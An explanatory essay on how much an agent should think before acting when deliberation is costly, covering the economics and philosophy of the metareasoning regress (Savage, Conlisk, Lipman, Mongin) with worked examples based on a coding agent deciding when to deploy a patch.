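# How much an AI agent should think before acting when thinking is costly

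## What it costs to think before acting

Deliberation cost is whatever an agent uses up by thinking before it acts: money, energy, time, or chances that pass meanwhile. People, firms and computer programs all pay it. The standard theory of rational choice leaves it out, and in 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of that theory's founders, illustrated the omission with a bet on the number pi. Suppose a person has to risk money on some remote digit of pi. Full compliance with the theory requires her to work the digit out, even if the computation costs more than she could win. Savage thought this plainly wasteful. He asked whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". (The published article garbled the passage; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded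 Rationality* gives it from Savage's draft.)

The theory tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. That is less than 5, so she should carry the umbrella.

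That sum leaves out the effort of calculating it. The theory ranks acts from a list of acts, probabilities and values, but doesn't account for how the agent arrived at the ranking or at what expense. It also ignores the effort of thinking for a deeper reason. The laws of probability give every logical or mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent who obeys them is certain of the millionth digit of pi before doing any arithmetic. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Suppose a bet pays $10 for the right digit and computing it costs $15. A blind guess wins one time in ten and is worth $1 on average, while computing the digit loses $5, so any sensible person guesses. But if she gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, she breaks the theory's rules, which require a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest.

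No physical agent comes near this standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person who wants to know whether their beliefs are consistent. With only 140 logically independent beliefs, there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases to check, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

### Thinking and gathering information

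Savage's bettor knows the definition of pi, which determines every digit, but she has not done the calculation. The economist Barton Lipman gives an example with the same structure in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). An agent can take $100, or it can take a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can read the number and knows what a prime is, but it cannot tell which option pays more until it works out whether the number is prime.

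Gathering information differs from thinking, and expected utility theory handles it easily. The walker with the umbrella could pay for a weather forecast. If the forecast is always right, she carries the umbrella on wet days and leaves it behind on dry ones, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 instead of 5. The forecast is therefore worth up to 2 units of utility to her. This works because she can coherently assign rain a probability of 0.6 before she hears the forecast. By the same calculation, computing the digit of pi is worth nothing, because the theory's rules imply that she already knows it.

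Theorists have tried to solve this problem by finding something for the agent to be coherently uncertain about. The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and tells the bettor only part of what he knows. She can then be coherently uncertain, but about the accomplice rather than the digit. Lipman instead lets the agent treat logically impossible states of the world as possible. On this account, computation is how the agent recognises that some of those states are impossible and rules them out.

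A coding agent is a program in which a language model searches code, edits files and runs commands. Suppose one has changed an online shop's payment code to fix a bug. A short set of tests passes, and the agent must decide whether to deploy the change now or run another check first. Rereading the change for mistakes would count as thinking, because the agent already has all the relevant information. It would be gathering information if it queried the live database to see what customers have typed into the payment form.

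Running more tests can be computation or information gathering. If the program is deterministic and the agent has all of its code, the test result follows from what the agent already has, as a digit of pi follows from pi's definition, and running the test only works it out. If the result depends on a bank's server, the test gives the agent new information. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, similarly observes that not all of an agent's checks are internal computations, and that a single tool call may both return information and change something in the environment.

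Coding agents sometimes keep working after they have enough evidence that they cannot succeed without help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents solvable repair tasks and then sabotaged the environment, for example by making the source files read-only, so that only outside help could restore progress. The agents collected enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs on such tasks, but a third of the runs continued until the budget ran out. Another observation would have added little for those agents, which either failed to draw the conclusion or drew it and kept going. The figures do not separate these two cases.

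### What thinking uses up

The most obvious cost is money, because companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on 500 real software problems. The agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as models that only answered or discussed coding questions. Most of the bill came from input, because each step feeds the whole history of the run back into the model. A check late in a run therefore tends to cost more than the same check early on.

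Two runs of one agent on the same problem could differ as much as thirtyfold in tokens, and accuracy tended to peak at intermediate token use. This does not prove that extra work makes a patch worse. A run may use many tokens because it has already gone wrong, and the runs that used the most contained many repeated views and edits of the same file. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, all of them guessed too low, and their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

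*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined what coding agents do after their own tests first pass. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, issued 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the run's cost in one software framework and 66% in another. In the first framework, the agent then submitted exactly the patch it already had in 80–87% of those runs. Some of this extra work is pure repetition, and guidelines in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tell agents to run a validation command only once for each state of the code. This advice is sound for deterministic tests but weaker for tests that fail intermittently, because a second run can reveal something new.

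Delay does harm even if the computation is free, because the shop's customers cannot pay until the fix goes live. How long they wait depends heavily on which check the agent picks. In logs from *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), a full test run with 1,426 passing tests took 284 seconds, while a targeted run of 38 tests on another task took less than one second.

The world may also change while the agent thinks, which is worse than a delay because it can make the answer out of date. If a colleague changes the same payment code while the full tests are running, the agent's results apply to an old version of the program. GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* describes a standard remedy, a queue that tests each change against the latest version of the shared code together with the changes ahead of it.

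The effect is starker in games. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on six types of video game, either pausing the game while the model thought or letting it run. In one round of Snake, turning left was safe when the model looked at the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667, so the turn came one move too late and the snake died in a collision. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol, which needed about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, which answered in about half a second, in five of the six game types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was not enough to do well, as no model averaged above 16.62.

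The penalty is smaller when the world changes more slowly relative to the model. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test of robot-like tasks in which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 dynamic tasks with the world paused and 17 in real time. Success rates can also fail to reflect the damage. On a safety benchmark described in the same survey, agents completed about as many tasks in real time as with the world paused, but had twelve times as many collisions in real time.

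Finally, an agent thinking about one task is usually not working on another, so the minutes and tokens it spends on the payment fix can't go to the next bug report. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and it depends on what other work is waiting. The opportunity cost of a five-minute test run is small on an idle night and much larger when ten urgent reports are waiting. Cherniak used this point to argue against the ideal of perfectly consistent beliefs, because people nearly always have something better to do, even by purely intellectual standards, than hunt for the last contradiction.

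These costs come in different units, and weighing them against a better decision requires a conversion rate. Yang and colleagues write the value of stopping at a given point as λQ − cost, where Q is 1 if the patch at that point is correct and 0 otherwise, and λ is the value of a correct patch in units of computing cost. They report cost and correctness separately rather than choose one λ for everybody. A bank would set λ much higher than a hobby project would, so it should run more checks.

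### Terms for the decision to stop

The base decision is the choice about the world that an agent finally has to make. For the coding agent, it is whether to deploy the patch, revise it or leave the old code in place. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning to decide which computation to do next and when to stop. For the coding agent, this includes choosing whether to run the full tests before deploying or only the quick ones. AI researchers have built a theory of metareasoning around the value of a computation, which is how much it is expected to improve the base decision, minus its cost.

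Long before that theory, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited time should satisfice rather than look for the best option. To satisfice is to set a standard for what is good enough, examine options one by one, and take the first that meets the standard. A person looking for an apartment this way decides what rent, size and distance from work she will accept, then signs for the first place that qualifies, without listing every apartment in the city and estimating her chance of getting each.

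Yang and colleagues tested a rule of this sort for coding agents. The rule submits a patch once the agent's tests have passed on it twice with no change in between. In a replication on 386 new runs, it cut costs by 23%, and the share of problems solved fell by 1.0 percentage point. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than two points. Satisficing also requires choosing a standard. A buyer who accepts the first car on the lot has set the standard too low, but working out a sensible one may take as much effort as the search it was meant to shorten.

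Stopping early is easiest with an anytime algorithm, one that an agent can interrupt at any point and still get a usable answer. For example, a route planner that keeps the best route it has found so far can improve its answer with more time but cannot make it worse. A coding agent resembles an anytime algorithm after its first edit, since some patch exists after every command. This let Yang and colleagues replay recorded runs and score every intermediate patch with tests that the agent never saw. But the resemblance is imperfect because the agent can't reliably tell which of its patches is best. Later changes repaired some patches and broke others, and for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they broke more than they repaired.

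Researchers often describe a series of such choices as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. For the deployment case, a state could consist of the current code and the test results so far. The actions would be to run a check, edit the code or deploy. Each check would carry a small negative reward. Deployment would carry a large reward, positive if the patch works and negative if it does not.

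In the usual form of the model, the state doesn't change until the agent acts, however long the agent thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that conventional training for reasoning language models relies on the same assumption. To include deliberation cost, a modeller has to count thinking steps among the actions and penalize them.

Language models have made all this an everyday engineering problem. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and each token of that reasoning takes time and money. The computation a trained model uses while answering is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Users can often set the amount; GPT-6.1-sol, for example, played the video games at "medium" reasoning effort. Developers can also leave the choice to the agent, which then has to think about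 that too. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a study of agents with large computing allowances, concludes that as runs grow longer, deciding what work is worth doing "becomes work in its own right". If the coding agent considers whether the full test run is worth five minutes, that decision also uses tokens and time. What determines the right amount of thinking, if finding that amount also takes thinking?

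## The best amount of thinking, and why the calculation has no natural end

Economists say an agent should keep thinking while it expects another minute of thought to improve its decision by more than the minute costs, and stop when the two amounts are equal. William Baumol and Richard Quandt stated this rule in 1964, in a passage quoted in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996). In an "optimally imperfect decision", they wrote, the marginal cost of more refined calculation (the cost of the last small unit of it) equals its marginal expected yield. The decision is imperfect because the agent stops before it is sure of the best act, but optimal because further thinking would have cost more than it was worth.

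The idea predates the formula. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" where deliberation costs more than it is worth. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, says this has an "uncomfortable ring of paradox". Baumol and Quandt avoid the paradox by asking only how much to calculate. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, soon applied the same reasoning to choosing between whole methods of analysis. The decision maker sets out the main decision, estimates what each method would contribute and cost, and picks the most economic one.

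Baumol and Quandt wrote that one can "easily" formulate the right marginal condition. As Conlisk points out, they did not present a model of it, and few economists did in the next thirty years.

### Adding the cost of thinking to a decision

Conlisk gave a simple model in a survey of bounded rationality, the study of decision makers whose ability to reason is limited. The model starts with an ordinary problem, P, in which an agent chooses X to make a payoff Π(X) as large as possible. X could be a price, a route or a patch, and X* is the best choice. The agent has all the information it needs to calculate the payoff of any X, but it hasn't yet worked out which X is best, just as the bettor hadn't worked out her digit of pi.

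The next ingredient is a "deliberation technology", a formula for how effort turns into decisions:

X(T) = G(T, X*, X₀, u)

T is the amount of effort, and X(T) is the resulting decision. With no effort, the agent makes a rule-of-thumb decision, X₀. More effort brings the decision closer to X* on average, and unlimited effort reaches X*. The random disturbance u represents the unpredictability of thinking, since an agent that could foresee where its reasoning would lead would already have the answer.

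If each unit of effort costs C, the agent has a new problem, F(P), which is to choose the T that maximizes the expected payoff minus the cost of thinking.

E{Π[X(T)]} − CT

It follows that at the best T, the expected payoff from a little more effort equals C. If C is prohibitive, the agent doesn't think at all and follows its rule of thumb. If C is zero, it thinks without limit and chooses X*, as the standard theory requires. Between these extremes, its decision is a mixture of habit, reasoning and luck. Conlisk concedes that the model doesn't look much like human cognition, but its purpose is to express a tradeoff, like the production functions economists use for factories, which aren't realistic descriptions either.

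He then sorts economic models into four categories, according to which problem the agent faces and whether it optimises or follows an adaptive rule, meaning one that does not calculate the best answer. For example, a shop might have to set a price. In most of economics, the shop charges the most profitable price, which is the optimal solution to P. In most models of bounded rationality, the shop still faces P but follows a rule, such as adding 30% to its costs. In a much smaller group of models, the shop faces F(P) and spends the best amount of effort on working out its price. Conlisk calls this optimal imperfection, after Baumol and Quandt. In the smallest group, the shop faces F(P) but uses a rule to decide its effort too, such as spending an afternoon on every price.

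In a later model of optimal imperfection, from Chaves's *Essays on Bounded Rationality* (2015), the agent either incurs a fixed cost and finds the best act or takes a default choice for free. Chaves applies the model to two identical firms that must each decide how much to produce. Surprisingly, at intermediate costs of thinking, one firm may think while the other produces the default quantity. Each firm decides whether to think by comparing the benefit of thinking with its cost, but the model includes no cost for that comparison.

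### A worked example

Suppose the coding agent from the online shop has a patch ready and could deploy it now. Thinking about the patch for T minutes raises the expected value of its decision by 100(1 − e^(−T/10)) dollars, compared with deploying at once. Each minute costs $2 in tokens and lost sales. The returns diminish, so the first ten minutes add $63, the next ten $23, and the ten after that less than $9.

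The value of a little more thinking at time T is 10e^(−T/10) dollars per minute. Setting this equal to the cost of $2 per minute gives e^(−T/10) = 1/5, so the best T is 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 minutes.

| Minutes of thinking | Value of thinking ($) | Cost ($) | Net ($) | Value per further minute ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 39.3 | 10 | 29.3 | 6.07 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 20 | 43.2 | 3.68 |
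| 16.1 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 40 | 46.5 | 1.35 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 60 | 35.0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 99.3 | 100 | −0.7 | 0.07 |

Suppose the agent habitually thinks for ten minutes about every patch. This nets $43.2, $4.6 less than the best possible. Finding the best T is therefore worth at most $4.6 to this agent, which is the cost of 2.3 minutes of thinking. If working out when to stop would take longer than that, the agent should keep its habit.

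The agent doesn't know enough to follow this advice. The $4.6 figure is $47.8 minus $43.2, and $47.8 is part of the solution to the problem the agent is deciding whether to solve. Suppose it knows from experience that its habit nets about $43.2, and that no amount of thinking about a patch is worth more than $100. It can then conclude only that a better T would bring in at most another $56.8. To lower that limit to $4.6, it needs to know the shape of the curve, and learning the shape is most of the work of finding the best T.

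### The regress

Anyone who knows the curve can find the 16.1 minutes with one line of calculus. But the agent started thinking about T because it found the base decision hard, and Conlisk asks why a decision maker who cannot optimise P should be able to optimise F(P), which is often more complicated. *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, Collins's review of a book on rules of thumb, illustrates the problem with Charles Darwin, who once listed reasons for and against marrying. Suppose he has two reasons in favour and wonders whether to look for a third. To decide properly, he must consider what the third reason might be and how it would affect his choice, so in effect he has more to think about than a man who can list every reason without effort. This overstates the burden a little, since a rough estimate of how much another reason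 is likely to matter would be enough, though making that estimate also takes thought.

In Conlisk's notation, F is the operation of folding the cost of deliberation into a problem. The regress then runs as follows.

1. An agent faces a base decision, P, and solving P is costly.
2. To take that cost into account, the agent must solve F(P), which asks how much effort to spend on P.
3. Solving F(P) is also costly, and F(P) leaves this cost out.
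4. To take the new cost into account, the agent must solve F(F(P)), which asks how much effort to spend on F(P).
5. The same step applies to F(F(P)) and to every later problem in the series, because none of them includes the cost of its own solution.
6. So an agent that refuses to act until it has optimised against all its costs never acts.

Making each successive problem quicker to solve doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. Suppose P takes a minute to solve, F(P) half a minute, F(F(P)) a quarter of a minute, and so on. The whole series takes only two minutes, but the agent can't start, because before working on any problem it needs the answer to the next one up.

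Someone who rejects the conclusion can deny that thinking is costly at every level. At some level the answer may need no further thinking, for instance because a designer worked it out in advance. They can also reject the word "must" in steps 2 and 4, which assumes that a rational agent has to optimise every choice, including its choice of how to choose. Without that assumption the series can stop anywhere, but something other than optimisation then explains why it stopped there. Conlisk accepts this. To him, the regress seems to block any attempt to make optimisation the ultimate basis of all behaviour, and he thinks economists need some other hypothesis, such as learning or adaptation, to escape it.

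Lipman directs the argument at the people who build models. If an agent chooses its acts imperfectly because perfect choice takes effort, an economist has no obvious reason to assume that it chooses its methods perfectly. The agent with the 500-digit number, for example, could try a calculator, buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, but it may not know whether the calculator can handle the number or which of the other options would help. Each attempt to list the agent's options reveals more uncertainty, which creates more options. On this reading the economist, rather than the agent, has to work through the infinite series to find a complete description of what the agent could do. Lipman proves that a series of this kind settles if the economist carries it far enough. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) constructs a simple case in which the series of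 optimal solutions usually does not settle.

### Early statements of the problem

Philosophers described a similar regress before economists did. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. Planning can also be done well or badly, so it would need earlier planning, and so on without end. Ryle thought this showed the view was absurd. Mongin, who quotes the passage, replies that an infinite series can be harmless and doesn't by itself refute a theory. Ryle's version also leaves out the time or money that, for the economists, every extra level takes from the base decision.

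Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of a 1954 book, introduces the problem with a bet on eggs. A person holds a brown egg and a white egg, and an experimenter offers her a dollar if she can name one that is good. The theory requires her to name the same egg whatever the size of the prize. Savage saw that a real person might not, because she might choose carelessly for a penny, then think harder for a dollar and change her mind. He preferred to handle this by "deliberately pretending" that consideration takes no effort, though he admitted that this is far from true in complicated situations. It would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that the person must decide on. He had not explored that idea carefully, but suspected that it led to "fruitless and endless regression". He returned to this worry in 1967, when he wrote about the digits of pi.

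Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, mentioned the issue in 1968, as did several economists in the following years. Conlisk quotes two of them. In 1975 Sidney Winter, writing about the theory of the firm, considered an optimisation that covers everything "including its own costs" and thought it might involve the logical difficulties of self-reference. Savage had worried about a series with no last member, whereas Winter had in mind a single problem that contains itself, like a form that asks how long it took to fill in, counting that question. The form's question can have an answer, but we can't assume that a costly optimisation has one.

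The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen wrote in 1977 that how far to take an analysis is itself an optimisation problem, but a peculiar one, because ultimately nobody can analyse it. He concluded that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

These remarks were mostly asides. By 1996 Conlisk had found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail: Lipman's, one by the philosopher Holly Smith, and Mongin and Walliser's *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988).

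### Stopping at the second problem

Conlisk advises modelling P and F(P) and, at least at first, neglecting the rest. P is the question of what the perfect decision is, and F(P) is the question of how much effort to put into approximating it. He considers both sensible questions about behaviour but calls F(F(P)) "overly convoluted". He adds that economists have stopped at F(P) in any case.

He does not prove that this is safe. He considers whether repeated experience could lead an agent to the best T, but finds that the conditions for this are delicate. A modeller may therefore have to defend optimal imperfection as only "a compromise of expedience". He still thinks the approach is a big improvement on models that leave out the cost of deliberation.

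This is reasonable advice for economists, who often want to know how behaviour changes with circumstances and can use F(P) to find out. If the cost of thinking in the example falls from $2 to $1 a minute, the best amount rises from 16.1 minutes to 23. An economist can work this out once, at no cost to the agent in the model, but an agent that has to solve F(P) itself pays for that work and delays its base decision while doing it.

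### Why the stakes often shrink

For such an agent, a better reason to stop early is that there is often little left to gain. In the example, thinking for 20 minutes overshoots the best amount by almost a quarter but still nets $46.50, only $1.30 less than the maximum. Close to the best point, the loss in dollars is roughly 0.1 × (error in minutes)², so an error of two minutes loses about 40 cents. Any amount of thinking from 10 to 23 minutes earns at least 90% of the maximum net value. Small errors also matter little near the top of any other smooth curve, because there another minute adds almost as much value as it costs.

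The stakes can shrink again one level up. The agent loses $4.60 by following its ten-minute habit. Suppose that thinking about T for S minutes, at the usual $2 a minute, recovers $4.6(1 − e^(−S)) of that loss. The best S is then ln 2.3, or about 50 seconds, for a net gain of $0.93. An agent that went on to think about how to choose S would have less than a dollar to gain, which is the cost of under half a minute of thought. If the agent learns about T only a third as fast, it should not think about T at all.

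Thorstad illustrates the general point with saving for retirement. The first problem is how many dollars to save this year. The next adds a choice of methods for working out the amount, and the one after that adds a choice of ways to select a method. He argues that the mental effort needed to solve these problems rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits of the added complexity soon diminish. He takes this as one reason to doubt that limited agents face the higher-level problems at all.

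Small stakes limit what an agent can gain by thinking at a higher level, but not what it can lose. If it spends twenty minutes choosing S, it pays $40 to try to gain 93 cents, and the arithmetic gives it no reason to stop unless it already has some idea that the possible gain is small.

The example also assumes that higher-level thinking can change only the amount of thinking and not the method. Suppose the agent could find a way of checking patches that works twice as fast, so that T minutes are worth 100(1 − e^(−T/5)) dollars. If it still thought for ten minutes, it would net $66.5, a gain of more than $23. That is five times what it could gain by perfecting T with the slower method. Finding a better method can therefore matter far more than finding the best amount of thinking, and an agent that adjusts only the amount will miss the larger gain.

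### When they do not shrink

A deadline makes the net value of thinking drop suddenly at the cutoff. Suppose the shop's biggest sale of the year starts in 18 minutes, and a decision made after that is worthless. Thinking for 20 minutes, which was nearly harmless before, now loses $40 instead of netting $46.50. Any time the agent spends choosing T also counts toward the 18 minutes. The language model that steered its snake into a collision missed its deadline by only 157 milliseconds.

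Stopping too soon does more harm when an act is irreversible. The damage from a bad patch ends when the shop rolls it back, unless the patch has permanently deleted something like customers' payment records. Suppose the value of thinking about such a patch approaches $10,000 rather than $100, with the same curve and the same cost per minute. The best amount of thinking is now 62 minutes, for a net of about $9,856, and the ten-minute habit falls short of that by more than $3,500. Thinking too long loses much less, since 100 minutes would still net about $9,800. An agent that can recognise irreversible acts could therefore think much longer about them without calculating exactly how long.

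The marginal condition identifies the best stopping point only if the returns to thinking diminish, and often they don't. Someone who has done half the work of computing a remote digit of pi may be no more likely to get it right than someone who guesses. Suppose each minute of thinking costs $2 and yields nothing until the thirtieth, which yields the whole $100. The best plan is to think for 30 minutes and net $40. But an agent that compares marginal cost with marginal benefit gives up at the start, because the next minute seems to add nothing. One that gives up after 29 minutes loses $58. The hardest case is when the agent doesn't know how its returns will change as it thinks longer. After sixteen minutes without a result, it can't tell whether the answer will come at minute 30, which would justify going on, or at minute 300, which would not. Choosing when to give up then matters about as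 much as the base decision.

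## Whether the regress converges: two formal answers

A theory that produces an infinite series is not necessarily flawed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two such theories. In arithmetic, every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many numbers, and few people object. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, then there are infinitely many past events. This series has the same structure, but people object to it because separate evidence that time had a beginning suggests that there were only finitely many past events.

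Gilbert Ryle thought that a regress alone was enough to refute the view that intelligent planning must come before every intelligent act. Some readers have complained that nobody ever held this view. In *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, Kremer (2017) defends Ryle by finding very similar views in the work of G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing.

Ryle's opponents could answer that people know the principles behind their acts only implicitly, so considering those principles doesn't have to be a separate act. Ryle called this a "shuffle" and objected that a person can acknowledge a principle openly and still perform badly. Kremer also describes a different answer, which Ian Gallie anticipated in 1948 and Jerry Fodor and Jason Stanley later developed. On their view, automatic mechanisms that are not intelligent can produce the thinking behind an intelligent act, and the regress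 stops there.

Mongin makes a more basic objection to Ryle's assumption that he only had to show that the series was infinite. Game theorists routinely assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, every player knows that every player knows them, and so on. They also call a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some strategy of the other player, which is itself a best reply to some strategy of the first player, and so on. Both series can be infinite, yet theorists can restate both ideas without mentioning infinity, and nobody considers them absurd.

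These examples answer Ryle only in part. The levels of common knowledge are facts about what the players know, and nobody has to work through them one by one. Planning, however, takes time. If each act of planning takes at least a thousandth of a second, a person cannot complete infinitely many of them before acting, so the series is more like the chain of past events than like the natural numbers. Ryle's argument therefore works against anyone who requires a separate act of thinking before every act, including acts of thinking. It does not apply to the economists' regress unless the agent must carry out each level as a step.

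An economist can ask what each level of a regress would recommend without supposing that anyone works through them all. Mongin defines a regress of decisions as harmless if it settles, meaning that every level beyond some point recommends the same decision, and as vicious otherwise. If the third level recommends that the coding agent run the full tests, and all later levels agree, the agent gains nothing by going further. Mongin also mentions a looser definition, under which the recommendations only have to approach a limit, but finds it less plausible. On either definition, whether a regress settles depends on the particular payoffs and costs, so the regress argument can't refute a whole class of theories at once, as Ryle hoped it would.

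### Rules for choosing rules

Mongin adapted his model from a more abstract framework that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. It covers the cost of calculating but leaves out the cost of formulating the problem. It also assumes that the agent optimises at every level and never switches to another method such as satisficing, though he thinks a regress could dislodge the method too. The model has five ingredients:

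- a finite set of states, with at least two members, where a state e is a fact that affects the agent's payoff, such as the weather or a price;
- a finite set of decisions, d;
- a payoff U(e, d) for each decision in each state;
- rules, each of which assigns a decision to every state, so that r(e) is the decision that rule r recommends in state e;
- a cost C₁(e, r) for using rule r in state e.

At the first level, the agent ignores the cost of rules. Its best rule, r₁*, recommends the decision with the highest payoff in every state. At the second level, the agent counts the cost of the rule. In each state e, it looks for the rule r that maximises

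U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r)

The answer may differ from state to state, so the second-level solution, r₂*, is a rule for choosing rules. Using r₂* has its own cost, C₂, which enters the calculation only at the third level. At each higher level, the calculation likewise includes the cost of the level below but not its own.

Mongin assumes that, at every level, a rule costs more the more distinct recommendations it contains. "Carry an umbrella if it rains and leave it at home if it doesn't" contains two, so it costs more than "always carry an umbrella". From this assumption, Mongin argues that either r₁* recommends the same decision in every state, or the series never settles.

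1. Suppose that r₁* recommends different decisions in two states, e and f.
2. At the second level, compare r₁* in state e with the constant rule "always do r₁*(e)". Both recommend the same decision in e, so they have the same payoff there. The constant rule costs less, because it contains only one recommendation. The second level therefore never chooses r₁*.
3. It chooses "always do r₁*(e)" in state e and "always do r₁*(f)" in state f. These are different rules, so r₂* also contains at least two distinct recommendations.
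4. Step 2 now applies to r₂*. In state e, the third level replaces it with the cheaper instruction "always use the rule r₂*(e)". In state f it gives a different instruction, so the fourth level replaces the third-level rule, and so on without end.

If r₁* is constant, on the other hand, no rule is cheaper or has a higher payoff, and the series settles at once.

Mongin's own example is a firm whose only input is labour. The state is the hourly wage, and the firm pays programmers that same wage to work out how much to produce. Suppose the wage is either $20 or $40. Making 100 units takes 40 hours and brings in $1,800, while making 60 units takes 20 hours and brings in $1,200. At the low wage, the profit is $1,000 on 100 units and $800 on 60 units. At the high wage, it is $200 on 100 units and $400 on 60 units. Suppose a rule takes one hour of programming for each distinct output level it contains.

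| Rule | Hours of programming | Net profit at $20 wage ($) | Net profit at $40 wage ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make 100 | 1 | 980 | 160 |
| Always make 60 | 1 | 780 | 360 |
| Make 100 at $20, 60 at $40 | 2 | 960 | 320 |
| Make 60 at $20, 100 at $40 | 2 | 760 | 120 |

The first-level solution is to make 100 units at the low wage ($20) and 60 at the high one ($40). At the second level, the firm saves an hour of programming by choosing "always make 100" when the wage is $20 and "always make 60" when it is $40. But somebody then has to check the wage and pick between those two rules, which costs more than using the same rule every time. At the third level, the firm avoids that cost by adopting "always make 100" as a fixed choice when the wage is $20.

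The rule does not settle, but from the first level on the firm always makes 100 units when labour is cheap and 60 when it is expensive. Mongin distinguishes the rule from the act when he sets up the model, and notes that the levels need not agree on either. His proof establishes disagreement only about the rule. Someone who just wants to know how many units to make could stop at the first level and lose only the cost of some programming.

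Step 3 of the proof also requires that constant rules all cost about the same, a condition Mongin does not state. Suppose that "always make 60" takes 12 hours of programming because the smaller batch is awkward to schedule, and that any rule with two output levels takes 13. At the high wage, "always make 60" now loses $80, while "always make 100" still nets $160. The second-level solution is therefore "always make 100" at both wages. Because this solution is constant, every later level leads to the same output if fixed choices at the higher levels all cost the same, and the series converges. In this example, the cost of thinking changes what the firm produces without causing an endless regress.

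### How much depends on knowing the state

Mongin himself points out that the model is special in having the same state influence every level of decision. In the firm, the same programmers work at every level for the same wage. He says that the levels could use different kinds of programmer as long as their wages stayed in fixed proportion, but that the regress would "completely change in character" if the state did not influence all the costs together.

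The wage sets the price of programming and determines which rule each level selects. The same proof would work without the first effect. If programmers charged a flat $20 for each output level whatever the wage, "always make 100" would still beat the two-part rule by $20 at the low wage, and "always make 60" would still beat it by $20 at the high wage.

The proof works only if the wage is known before each level selects a rule. Suppose the firm has to adopt its rule a week early, when the two wages are equally likely. On average, "always make 100" and "always make 60" each net $570, while the rule that makes 100 at the low wage and 60 at the high one nets $640. The second level's choice now matches the first's. It is also the same whatever the wage turns out to be, so no cheaper constant choice can replace it, and the regress ends immediately.

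In this example, the regress fails to settle only because of the assumption that the state can be observed at every level without effort. A firm that already knows today's wage has no use for a rule about tomorrow's. The hour of programming it saves at the second level is the time needed to respond to the wage, and the model moves that hour up a level each time instead of removing it.

But agents often know the state when they choose a method. A coding agent deciding how to test a change already knows that it has edited the payment code, so it only needs the rule "run the full tests", and working out a policy for every file in the project would be a waste. The higher levels of Mongin's series then add nothing useful, but they don't change what the agent should do either. Mongin thinks other plausible assumptions about costs would also prevent the series from settling in at least some states,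 but he doesn't specify them.

### Whether optimising can be irrational

Mongin uses the regress to argue that in some circumstances it is positively irrational to optimise. This goes further than Herbert Simon, who treated optimising as one way of being rational among several and held that satisficing sometimes serves an agent better. Mongin's standard is reflective coherence, which requires a principle to lead to the same conclusions whether one applies it to the situation alone or to the situation together with one's way of applying the principle. He compares this to the moral requirement not to use means that defeat one's own end, such as promoting tolerance by killing the intolerant. The firm violates the standard because optimising its output calls for one rule and optimising its optimisation calls for another.

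Mongin asks whether it is rational to optimise, and he doesn't see how anyone can answer that without checking whether the principle of optimisation supports its own use. Defenders of optimisation may reply that this kind of coherence is irrelevant. Mongin grants that it may not matter to an economist who only wants to predict behaviour, and he suggests that Simon was silent about the regress for this reason.

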